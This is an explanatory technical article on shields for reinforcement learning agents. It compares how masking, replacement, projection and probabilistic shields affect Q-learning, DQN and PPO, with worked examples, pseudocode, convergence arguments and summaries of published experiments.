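# Shielded Q-learning and shielded PPO: how a safety layer changes what a reinforcement learning agent does and learns

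## What is a shield, and what are the two kinds of learner it is attached to?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings return a number as a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total future reward. Some errors, such as driving a car into a wall, are too harmful to make even once. A shield is a component that changes the agent's choice of action according to a safety rule, during training, deployment or both.

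Researchers have put shields on two families of learner. Q-learning and its neural-network version, DQN, estimate how much reward each action will bring and use those estimates to choose an action. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly adjusts the probability of each action. A shield that blocks the same action in the same state can affect the two differently because they use the recorded actions and rewards differently.

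### The decision problem

The standard model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle these probabilities, whatever happened earlier. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

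*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses the example of a corridor of three cells in which the agent can move up or down. An exit beyond each end of the corridor ends the episode, but only the lower exit gives a reward, of 1. With $\gamma = 0$, only immediate rewards count, so only the step from the bottom cell through the lower exit has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, a detour doesn't reduce the return, so "up" is as good as "down" from the middle cell. With $\gamma = 0.9$, heading straight down is worth 1 from the bottom cell, 0.9 from the middle and 0.81 from the top, and any detour is worth less.

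These numbers are called action values, or Q-values. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. The state value $V_\pi(s)$ is the average of the action values in $s$, weighted by the probability that $\pi$ chooses each action.

Suppose, as an addition to Murphy's example, that the upper exit leads off a cliff. The reward there is 0, the same as for an ordinary step, so the rewards don't indicate the danger. The safety rule "never leave by the upper exit" does, by marking "up" as unsafe in the top cell only.

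### Q-learning, SARSA and DQN

A Q-learner keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the action values under the best possible policy, and it needs some way to turn the estimates into behaviour. The greedy choice is the action with the highest estimate. An agent that only ever chooses greedily may never find out that another action is better, so the usual fix is ε-greedy choice: with probability $1-\varepsilon$ take the greedy action, and with probability $\varepsilon$ take an action at random. Softmax (or Boltzmann) choice instead makes the probabilities depend on the size of the estimates:

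$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the actions. Murphy compares the two rules for two actions, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$. When the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, the ε-greedy agent takes the worse action 5% of the time and the softmax agent takes it 45% of the time. When the estimates are 1 and 9, the ε-greedy agent still takes the worse action 5% of the time, and the softmax agent almost never does. This is a drawback of ε-greedy for safety, because the agent keeps trying an action at a fixed rate until someone lowers $\varepsilon$, even if it has correctly estimated that the action is terrible.

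After each step from $s$ to $s'$, with action $a$ and reward $r$, Q-learning changes one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,y, \qquad \text{where } y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

Here $y$ is the update target, the number towards which the estimate moves, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far it moves (with $\eta = 1$, all the way). If all estimates in the corridor start at 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$, the first trip through the lower exit sets the estimate for "down" in the bottom cell to 1. Value then spreads backwards from the reward by one cell per trip, so the second trip sets "down" in the middle cell to 0.9 and the third sets "down" in the top cell to 0.81.

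SARSA is similar to Q-learning and is named after the five things it records (state, action, reward, next state, next action). It replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action the agent takes next, so its target is $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$. Suppose the agent moves from the middle cell to the bottom cell, where the estimates are 1 for "down" and 0.81 for "up", and its next move is an exploratory "up". Q-learning's target is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, while SARSA's is $0.9 \times 0.81 \approx 0.73$. SARSA's estimates therefore include the effect of exploration on the agent's return, while Q-learning's describe a greedy agent that never explores, even though an exploring agent produced the data.

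Tabular Q-learning, which stores one value for each state-action pair, provably converges to the optimal values if the agent visits every pair infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably. A shielded agent cannot meet the first condition as stated, because a shield is designed to prevent certain pairs from ever occurring.

A table is hopeless when the state is a camera image. The deep Q-network (DQN), famous for outperforming humans at various Atari games, uses a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one estimate per action. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the update target. DQN also adds two devices for stability:

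- A replay buffer stores past transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, and the algorithm trains on random batches from it. Each transition serves many times, and a batch no longer consists of nearly identical consecutive moments.
- A target network, which is an older frozen copy of the network, supplies the values inside the update target. Without it, every training step would move the target along with the estimate.

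Murphy attributes this instability to a combination called the deadly triad: function approximation (such as a neural network), targets that contain the agent's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one under study. In a classic counterexample with seven states, every reward is zero, so the correct value of every state is zero, but the parameters still grow without bound.

### The policy gradient and PPO

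PPO starts from the other end. A network with parameters $\theta$ outputs the action probabilities $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ themselves, and training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$. That direction is the policy gradient. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, give its general form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right]$$

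The factor $\Psi_t$ measures how well things went after action $a_t$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $a_t$ more likely in $s_t$. The algorithm samples actions, observes what follows, and raises or lowers each action's probability according to $\Psi_t$.

A raw return makes a poor score because it can push up every action the agent tries. If every return lies between 90 and 100, for example, only the small differences between the pushes show which actions are better. PPO instead uses an estimate of the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Advantages average to zero under the policy, so better-than-average actions become more likely and the others less likely. To estimate $V$, PPO trains a second output or network, called the critic. The critic never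 picks actions, whereas a Q-learner uses its estimates to pick them.

Step size matters more here than in ordinary supervised learning, because a bad update produces a bad policy, which then collects the next batch of data. PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, deals with this through a probability ratio. It compares the probability of a recorded action now with its probability when the agent took it:

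$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

Training then maximizes a clipped objective, in which the clip function holds the ratio between $1-c$ and $1+c$ (a common choice is $c = 0.2$):

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

Suppose an action had probability 0.5 when the agent took it. If its advantage is positive, the objective grows as the probability rises to 0.6 (a ratio of 1.2) and is flat above that, so this sample doesn't push the probability any higher. If the advantage is negative, the objective grows as the probability falls to 0.4 and is flat below that. The minimum handles the case where other samples have pushed the probability the wrong way. If an action with positive advantage has dropped to 0.35 (a ratio of 0.7), the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still raises the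 probability.

The two families also differ in which data they can use. An algorithm is on-policy if it learns about the same policy that produced the data, and off-policy if it learns about one policy from data that another policy produced. The table of algorithms in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists Q-learning and DQN as off-policy, and SARSA and PPO as on-policy. The formulas show why. Q-learning's target depends on which action looks best in $s'$, and what the agent did there is irrelevant, so a transition from an old version of the policy, or from the log of some other controller, is as usable as a fresh one. A replay buffer relies on exactly this. The policy gradient is an average over actions from the current policy, so PPO collects a batch, takes several gradient steps on it and throws it away. (During those steps the policy does drift a little from the one that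 collected the batch. The ratio corrects for the drift, and clipping limits it.)

A shield adds a second policy before any learning has happened. The agent's own network produces the base policy $\pi$, and the executed action comes from the shielded policy $\pi^+$. Off-policy algorithms are designed to accept data from other policies, but using an on-policy algorithm requires deciding which of the two policies its formulas refer to.

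### What a shield needs to know

The idea of a shield comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. In 2015, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a shield to a running system to enforce safety properties. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, and the 2018 conference version tested it on tabular Q-learning, SARSA and a deep Q-network. Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to enforce the safety rule and to interfere as little as possible, which means that it forbids an action only if the action could lead to a violation (an event in the environment that breaks the rule).

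To build such a shield, the designer needs a precise rule and an abstraction of the environment, meaning a simplified model of what can happen next. One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. The abstraction doesn't include energy use, which depends on the water level in some unknown way, so the learner has to find the levels that use less energy.

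A shield has to look ahead, which is why the limit is 93 litres even though nothing has gone wrong yet at 94. Computing a shield means solving a game between the agent and the environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how to solve it backwards. The method starts with the set of states that break the rule. It then adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has some response that leads into the set, and repeats this step until the set stops growing. The remaining states are safe, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent in them. In the overview's example, a drone flies between buildings in a wind, and one cell counts as dangerous because a gust could turn either of the two available moves into a collision.

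A shield doesn't require a model of the full MDP. The model can be coarse and leave out whatever is irrelevant to the rule, but it has to err on the side of caution. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) requires every action that a shield verifies as safe to be truly safe, but allows the shield to reject some safe actions by mistake. If the real tank fills faster than the model allows, the proof no longer applies. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable, because without a model there is no way to tell which actions are safe in a given state.

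Planning for the worst case can leave the agent with no permitted action, so the overview also describes shields that tolerate a small risk. For each action, such a shield computes the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a certain number of steps, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The overview calls this a probabilistic shield, but in the terms used here it is a hard shield, meaning one that treats each action in a state as either safe or unsafe and blocks every unsafe one.

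### Masking, replacement and projection

A hard shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding. We can compare them using the car in Yang and colleagues' paper, which has five actions. Its base policy does nothing with probability 0.1, accelerates with probability 0.5, brakes with probability 0.1, steers left with probability 0.1 and steers right with probability 0.2. There is probably an obstacle ahead. Suppose for now that a hard shield marks accelerating as unsafe and the other four actions as safe.

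Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. For a policy network, masking sets the probability of accelerating to 0 and rescales the others to 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A masked Q-learner takes the safe action with the highest estimate when it acts greedily, and draws only from the safe actions when it explores at random. Masking is simple to set up in practice because masked versions of both PPO and deep Q-learning exist.

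In replacement, the agent chooses an action, and the shield substitutes another if that action is unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues found two common ways to pick the substitute. One is to pick a safe action at random, which in the car example splits the 0.5 probability of accelerating evenly, adding 0.125 to each of the other four actions. The other is to use a fixed failsafe action such as braking, whose probability then rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Alshiekh and colleagues propose a third method, in which the agent ranks actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If a greedy Q-learner ranks all its actions by value, this method picks the same action as masking would.

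Projection is a form of replacement that substitutes the safe action closest to the original. If a driving agent selects an acceleration of 3 m/s² and anything up to 1 m/s² is safe, the car accelerates at 1 m/s². Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which is easy to define for accelerations but hard to define for a list like "brake, left, right", so it is used mostly in continuous control. It also affects exploration, because every acceleration above the limit is changed to the limit.

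A shield that acts after the agent chooses an action is easy to attach to almost any agent, including one that has finished training. But each intervention involves two actions, the one the agent proposed and the one the environment received, and the reward is for the second. With masking over a discrete set of actions, the environment always receives the action the agent chose.

### Probabilistic shields

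So far the verdict on accelerating has been yes or no. The car's sensors are less definite. They put the probability of an obstacle ahead at 0.8, and in Yang and colleagues' safety model, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. The chance of a crash is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, so accelerating is safe with probability 0.28. A probabilistic shield uses such numbers directly. It gives each action a probability of being safe and reweights the base policy by it:

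$$\pi^+(a|s) = \frac{P(\text{safe}|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)}{P_\pi(\text{safe}|s)}, \qquad P_\pi(\text{safe}|s) = \sum_a P(\text{safe}|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)$$

The denominator is the probability that an action from the base policy turns out safe. By Bayes' rule, $\pi^+(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$, given that the outcome was safe. An action gains probability if it is safer than the policy's average and loses probability if it is less safe.

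We assume for simplicity that the other four actions are certain to be safe, although Yang and colleagues' car may also have obstacles at its sides. Then $P_\pi(\text{safe}|s) = 0.5 \times 0.28 + 0.5 = 0.64$. The probability of accelerating falls from 0.5 to $0.14/0.64 \approx 0.22$, and the probability of every other action grows by a factor of $1/0.64 \approx 1.56$. The table compares this with the hard shield, which rules out accelerating altogether. The shielded columns are illustrations based on these simplified numbers and do not come from Yang and colleagues.

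| Action | Base policy | Probabilistic shield | Masking | Replacement by a random safe action | Replacement by braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.60 |
| Steer left | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| Steer right | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.20 |

Masking preserves the agent's preferences among the safe actions, so steering right stays twice as likely as steering left. Random replacement weakens those preferences. The probabilistic shield also preserves them here, but only because the four actions are equally safe. If the side obstacles are put back, with probability 0.2 on the left and 0.5 on the right, and steering into one is as dangerous as accelerating into one, then steering left is safe with probability 0.82, steering right with probability 0.55,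 and the policy's average is 0.532. The shield then raises the probability of steering right only from 0.2 to 0.207, because steering right is barely safer than average, and the probability of accelerating ends up at about 0.26.

The formula measures each action's safety relative to that average. If all five actions were safe with probability 0.28, the factor would cancel and the shield would change nothing. In the table, the car still accelerates about a fifth of the time, so a probabilistic shield lowers risk without removing it.

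The hard shield is the special case in which every $P(\text{safe}|s,a)$ is 0 or 1. Unsafe actions drop out of the numerator, and the denominator becomes the total base probability of the safe actions:

$$\pi^+(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{b\ \text{safe}} \pi(b|s)} \ \text{ if } a \text{ is safe, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

This is the same formula that Krasowski and colleagues give for a masked policy. An agent that samples from the base policy until the shield accepts an action also follows this distribution. If no action is safe, the denominator is 0 and the formula is undefined, so the designer needs a fallback such as an emergency stop.

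In shielded Q-learning, rescaling the probabilities after removing unsafe actions gives the same result as masking their estimates beforehand if the agent uses softmax choice, but the results can differ a great deal with ε-greedy choice. Suppose there are five actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the shield blocks only accelerating, which has the highest estimate. The base policy gives accelerating a probability of 0.92 and each other action 0.02. Removing accelerating and rescaling gives each of the other four 0.25, so the agent chooses among them uniformly at random. Masking first and then choosing ε-greedily gives the best safe action 0.925. A description of a shielded Q-learner therefore needs to state which method it uses.

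A shield can affect learning in other places besides the choice of action. The recorded data can hold either the action the agent proposed or the one the environment received. In a Q-learner's update target, the maximum can run over all actions in the next state or only the safe ones. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, can include a safety term weighted by the safety coefficient $\alpha$. The reward can include an intervention penalty, such as one point off each time the agent asks to accelerate and the car brakes instead.

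## How does masking unsafe actions change Q-learning and DQN?

A Q-learner uses its estimates both to choose an action and to compute the update target, and a mask can act in either place. Masking the choice is enough to stop the agent from ever taking a blocked action. To mask the target as well, let $\text{Safe}(s)$ be the set of actions that a hard shield allows in state $s$. The target then becomes

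$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b \in \text{Safe}(s')} Q(s',b)$$

The masked target does nothing for the safety of the current step. It makes the estimates describe a future in which the shield is still there. Grams (2023), in *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning*, describes a DQN with both masks, which we can write out as follows:

```
initialize network Q, target network Q' (a copy of Q), empty buffer D
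observe s and compute Safe(s)
repeat:
    with probability ε:  a ← random action from Safe(s)
    otherwise:           a ← action in Safe(s) with the highest Q(s, a)
    take a; observe r, s' and whether the episode ended
    compute Safe(s')
    store (s, a, r, s', ended, Safe(s')) in D
    draw a random batch of stored transitions i from D
    for each transition i in the batch:
        if the episode ended:  y_i ← r_i
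        otherwise:             y_i ← r_i + γ · max Q'(s'_i, b) over b in Safe(s'_i)
    take a gradient step to reduce the mean of (Q(s_i, a_i) − y_i)²
    every C steps: copy Q into Q'
    move on to s' (or start a new episode)
```

Masked DQN differs from ordinary DQN only in that it draws and maximizes over safe actions instead of all actions, and stores an extra item in the buffer. It's easy to mask the action choice but forget to mask the target, because the agent's behaviour looks equally safe either way.

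### Why masking only the choice can fail

In a small example with two states, the agent starts in $s$, where "stop" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while "go" gives 0 and leads to $s'$. In $s'$, the shield allows only one action, which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. It blocks another action whose estimated value started at 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true value of "go" is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, so the agent should stop.

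If the target has no mask, the maximum in $s'$ is over both actions and equals 10. The target for "go" is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the agent prefers "go" to "stop" forever and earns a discounted return of 0.45 per episode instead of 1. With the masked target, the estimate for "go" approaches 0.45 and the agent chooses "stop".

High initial values are usually harmless in Q-learning, and people sometimes choose them on purpose to encourage exploration. An unshielded agent would try the action valued at 10, receive its actual reward and lower the estimate. Here the shield blocks that action, so more training doesn't correct the estimate.

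Starting every estimate at 0 doesn't always solve this. Suppose the blocked action starts at 0 and the safe action in $s'$ is worth −2. The unmasked target for "go" is $0.9 \times 0 = 0$, and the masked one is $0.9 \times (-2) = -1.8$. If "stop" gives a reward of 1, the agent stops with either target, so the error doesn't affect its choice. If "stop" gives −1 instead, the agent with the unmasked target values "go" at 0, chooses it over "stop" and gets a return of −1.8. Negative rewards are common in practice, for example as a penalty for each time step.

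Since the estimates of blocked actions in a table never change, the unmasked learner is solving a different decision problem, in which the agent can take any blocked action, receive its initial value as a reward and end the episode. The final estimates for the safe actions are unaffected if no blocked action starts above the true value of the best safe action in its state. Otherwise, the error can spread back to every state from which the agent can reach that state.

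The same failure can occur even when the estimate for the blocked action is accurate. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two paths. The first leads safely to a return of 2. The second leads to a fork where an unsafe branch has a return of 3 and a safe branch has a return of 1. Ordinary Q-learning correctly learns that the second path can bring 3. If the designer adds a mask only after training, the agent takes the second path, finds the unsafe branch blocked, and gets 1. If the mask is included in the target during training, the agent learns that the fork is worth only 1 and takes the first path.

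If an agent's Q-values start at zero and it has a shield from its first step, it would get Kalweit and colleagues' example right even without a masked target, because it would never learn about the 3 and all the returns are positive. So their example is mostly a warning about agents that learn from unshielded data, such as logs, or that receive a shield only after training.

How much this matters depends on whether the shield changes which route is best. Grams trained agents for an obstacle-avoidance task with no obstacles present, then restricted their actions in testing. Masking the action values was the only effective method, although the agents' targets had never reflected any restriction. This is plausibly because a Q-function ranks all the actions, so when the best direction is blocked, the next best is often a small detour. In Kalweit and colleagues' example, there is no small detour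 because the agent has already given up the better path by the time it reaches the fork.

### Actions that a neural network never tries

In tabular Q-learning, the designer can give blocked actions a very low initial value, and that value won't change. This doesn't work in DQN, because the network's outputs share parameters. DQN's loss only includes the output for the action the agent took, so no training example directly corrects the output for a blocked action. But training on other states and actions changes the shared parameters, which also changes that output.

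The network can overestimate the value of a blocked action. For the car from the previous section, suppose accelerating is worth 8 on an open road. The shield always blocks accelerating near an obstacle, so the network has no data on it there and may generalize from the open road and output, say, 7. If braking near the obstacle is worth 3, an unmasked target gives every action that leads towards the obstacle a discounted future value of $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$ instead of $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. The problem is worst for actions that are attractive in most states and blocked in a few, as many actions that need a shield are.

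Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, address this problem without a hard mask. They collect data with a fixed behaviour policy $\pi_b$, which they assume visits only safe states, and they point out that a learner without any unsafe data has no signal to distinguish risky actions from safe ones. Their target replaces the maximum with a soft version, weighted by the behaviour policy:

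$$y = r + \gamma \lambda \ln \sum_b \tilde{\pi}_b(b|s') \exp\left(\frac{Q(s',b)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{\pi}_b$ is a smoothed version of the behaviour policy that gives every action at least a small probability, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the target favours actions that the behaviour policy would take. If $\tilde{\pi}_b$ were exactly 0 for a blocked action, that action's estimate would drop out of the sum, as it does with a mask, but because of the smoothing it keeps a small weight.

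In the two-state example, suppose the smoothed policy gives the blocked action in $s'$ a probability of 0.005 and the safe one 0.995. With $\lambda = 10$, the formula gives a target of about 0.52 for "go", so the agent correctly stops. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is about 4.2, and the agent goes. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula behaves like an ordinary maximum, so a probability of 0.005 is not small enough to suppress an estimate of 10. Lim and colleagues argue that smoothing doesn't affect safety, because the smoothed policy never acts in the environment. Their argument holds for the data they collect, but smoothing can still distort the values.

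Lim and colleagues trained several algorithms on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, using data from the same kind of behaviour policy. With discrete actions, most of the baselines, which included DQN, learned poorly or unstably, while the soft target led to optimal performance. The soft target did less well in continuous-action settings where the behaviour policy was a poor imitation of a dataset. None of the baselines was DQN with a shield's mask, so we can't tell how much of the improvement a simple mask would have achieved. The closest baseline was BCQ, which restricts the agent to actions that a learned model of the data considers likely.

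Some shielded Q-learning methods don't mask unsafe actions in the target. For example, the off-policy loss of PLTD, introduced in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024), takes the maximum over all next actions.

### Does masked Q-learning converge?

The usual convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply directly to a shielded agent, because the agent never tries some actions. We can get around this by treating the shielded task as a smaller MDP without the blocked actions. *Lecture Notes on Partially Known MDPs* (2021) states the theorem for MDPs whose available actions differ from state to state. In this version, the maximum in the target is taken over the actions available in the next state, and the theorem's conditions apply only to available actions.

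For a shielded agent with a table of values, this gives the following result. Suppose that:

- there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and $\gamma < 1$;
- the shield is a fixed function of the state and always allows at least one action;
- the agent takes every safe action in every state infinitely often (states that it can never reach under the shield don't count);
- for each safe pair, the learning rates $\eta_1, \eta_2, \dots$ satisfy $\sum_n \eta_n = \infty$ and $\sum_n \eta_n^2 < \infty$.

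Then, with probability 1, the estimates for safe actions converge to the values of the best policy that the shield allows. The two sums are the standard step-size conditions, which *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) also gives for ordinary Q-learning. The first lets an estimate move any distance from its starting point, and the second makes the noise from random transitions average out. A rate of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit satisfies both, but a constant rate of 0.1 fails the second, so the estimates keep fluctuating in a random environment.

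For the core of the proof, suppose two tables of estimates differ by at most $d$ on the safe actions. Then the highest safe value in any state also differs by at most $d$ between the tables, so the expected targets differ by at most $\gamma d$. The masked update therefore shrinks the largest disagreement to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, which means there can be only one solution. The argument doesn't use the values of blocked actions, so their initial values don't matter.

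This guarantee is about reward under the given shield. If the shield blocks some safe actions, the agent converges to the best policy the shield allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

Other methods get the same effect by assigning a value to blocked actions. The Assured Q-learning algorithm in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) sets the value of unsafe state-action pairs to $-\infty$, so the maximum over actions never selects them when a safe action is available. The algorithm has to detect which pairs are unsafe while it learns, and it provably detects all of them in finite expected time.

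Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, assign blocked actions a value of 0 instead, and they prove convergence even while the agent is still learning which actions are safe. Their proof requires all rewards to be non-negative, because otherwise a blocked action worth 0 could look better than the only safe one, as in the example where the safe action is worth −2. They report returns of about −21 on MediaStreaming, one of their test environments. Such returns require negative rewards, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover that task unless they shifted the rewards for training.

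These guarantees don't extend to neural networks. Masking the target removes one source of error from DQN, but the deadly triad can still make a masked DQN diverge.

### How the mask affects exploration

The convergence result depends on the agent continuing to try every safe action. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) splits the probability of visiting a state-action pair into the probability of reaching the state and the probability of selecting the action there. A mask affects both, because blocking the only route to a region makes every state in that region unreachable.

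With ε-greedy exploration, an agent with $k$ safe actions chooses each with probability at least $\varepsilon/k$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.025 with four safe actions and 0.05 with two. So the agent tries each remaining alternative more often as the shield blocks more actions, until only one action is left and there is nothing to explore. Because the shield blocks the dangerous actions, the designer can also keep $\varepsilon$ high for longer.

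Softmax choice also gives every safe action a positive probability, but that probability can be tiny. With a temperature of 1, an action whose estimate is 10 below the best has about 1/22,000 of the best action's probability. The theorem still applies if the estimates stay bounded, but learning may take impractically long. To mask a softmax choice, programmers usually add a huge negative number to the scores of blocked actions (Grams gives $-10^8$ as a common value), which makes their probabilities effectively zero. In a Q-learner, if a non-terminal next state has no safe action, the maximum over the masked scores is roughly $-10^8$. A single such target can ruin the network's estimates, so the code needs an explicit fallback.

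Even if the target is masked, the agent still needs to mask its choice of action. In the two-state example, the blocked action in $s'$ keeps its estimate of 10 even when the target is masked, because nothing ever updates it. So an ε-greedy agent still has to apply the mask before it picks the action with the highest estimate, however long it has trained.

### What the replay buffer has to contain

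Ordinary DQN stores the next state $s'$ to compute the target later. A masked target also needs $\text{Safe}(s')$, and there are two ways to provide it.

One option is to store the mask with the transition, as in the pseudocode. The agent needs this mask anyway to choose its next action, so storing it requires no further calls to the shield unless the episode ended. It also takes little memory, since the masks for a million transitions with five actions each take 5 megabytes at one byte per action. The other option, which Kalweit and colleagues use, is to recompute the mask from $s'$ whenever the transition appears in a batch. With batches of 32, this adds 32 calls to the shield per gradient step, which is slow if each call involves a long calculation.

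Recomputing is the better option if the shield changes during training, because stored masks then go out of date. It is also the only option for logged data that came without masks. But recomputing works only if $s'$ contains everything the shield uses. In Grams's setup it does not, because the environment supplies the allowed actions separately at each step, and the same observed state can come with different restrictions. For example, a drone might observe its own position but not the obstacles, so two visits to one position can have different masks. These masks can't be recomputed from the stored position, so the buffer has to store them.

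Something similar happens with rules that depend on history, such as the rule that a valve must keep each setting for three seconds. If the state omits the time since the last switch, the shield can't compute the mask from it. Storing the mask corrects the target for that transition, but the estimates are still ambiguous because a single entry $Q(s,a)$ covers situations with different futures. Goodall and Belardinelli solve this by extending the state with a small automaton that tracks progress towards breaking the rule, so that both the mask and the values can depend on that progress.

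### Deep Constrained Q-learning

Kalweit and colleagues tested the masked target in both tabular and neural-network Q-learning. Their tabular task is a version of the forked-path example with 1 to 10 distracting branches that lead to high returns through unsafe states. They compared masking with a penalty of $-\infty$ for entering an unsafe state. Masked Q-learning needed 25% fewer samples to find the best policy with one branch and up to 90% fewer with ten. This makes sense because the penalized agent has to discover each unsafe branch and propagate the penalty back to the start, whereas the masked agent knows which actions are unsafe from the outset. The comparison assumes that the agent is given the mask and doesn't have to learn it.

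The larger experiment concerns lane changes on a simulated highway. The agent can keep its lane, move left or move right, and a separate controller handles acceleration and the distance to the car ahead. The reward depends on how close the car is to its desired speed. There are three constraints:

- Safety: a planner that predicts the motion of other vehicles must consider the lane change safe.
- Keeping right: the agent has to use the right-hand lane when there is a gap of at least 10 seconds.
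- Comfort: the agent may change lanes at most twice in 10 seconds.

Unusually for a mask, the comfort constraint depends on what the agent will do over the next five steps, so the mask changes as the policy changes. Kalweit and colleagues estimate the number of upcoming lane changes with a second set of learned values and block actions that would exceed the limit. Their optimality proof for such constraints covers policy iteration, which uses known transition probabilities, but not the deep Q-learner in the experiments.

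All the agents trained for 2.5 million gradient steps on the same 500,000 transitions, collected by random exploration. The comparison included a DQN that applied the constraints only when choosing actions, one with penalties in the reward and one with penalties in the loss. For each penalty method, Kalweit and colleagues tried 50 random settings of the penalty weights. They averaged the results over 10 training runs, in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles.

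The DQN with the masked target was the only agent that satisfied all three constraints at every time step, and it also drove fast and had the lowest variance. The penalty methods produced either fast agents with many violations or slow agents with few. The DQN that masked only the action choice did worst. It never left its initial lane in any training run.

That last result is the most direct evidence for masking the target in a deep network, but the agents learned from a fixed batch of exploratory data. An agent shielded from the start would collect different data and might do better without the masked target. The agents trained with penalties differed from those with the masked target in speed, lane discipline and comfort. None of them violated the safety constraint, because it restricted the penalty agents' choice of action too.

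Kalweit and colleagues also trained the masked DQN on recordings of real traffic. They extracted about 20,000 transitions, with about 5,000 lane changes, from the HighD dataset, which contains 147 hours of aerial video of German highways. In simulated traffic, this agent performed as well as the one trained in simulation when there were 20 to 40 vehicles, but fell behind with 50 or more. It still outperformed the choice-only DQN, which had trained in the simulator. Human drivers presumably break the keep-right rule now and then, and the masked target lets the agent learn from their transitions without assuming that it will be allowed to break the rule later.

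### Planning with the shield in Dyna-Q

A masked target carries the shield's effects back to the values of earlier actions, but this takes training. If the shield starts blocking new actions after deployment, for instance because an obstacle has appeared, the old values are wrong and the new mask affects only which action the agent chooses. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, propose correcting the values immediately.

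Dyna-Q is a version of Q-learning that also builds a model of the environment from its experience. Between real steps, it performs extra "planning" updates on transitions from the model. Jin and colleagues take an agent that has finished training and add a shield that works as follows at each step:

1. Check whether the greedy policy would stay safe for the next $N$ steps. If so, follow it.
2. Otherwise, make a temporary copy of the Q-values for all states within $N+1$ steps.
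3. Perform $K$ planning updates on the copy. Each one samples a nearby state and action from the model, replaces the action if the shield would reject it, and updates the copy with the predicted result.
4. Choose an action from the copy by ε-greedy choice, and let the shield check it once more before the agent takes it.

The planning updates let the agent anticipate the shield's interventions a few steps ahead, while the final check provides the safety guarantee. Because the original Q-table never changes, the agent can return to its old route at once if a closed gate later opens. An agent that had overwritten its values might keep avoiding the gate.

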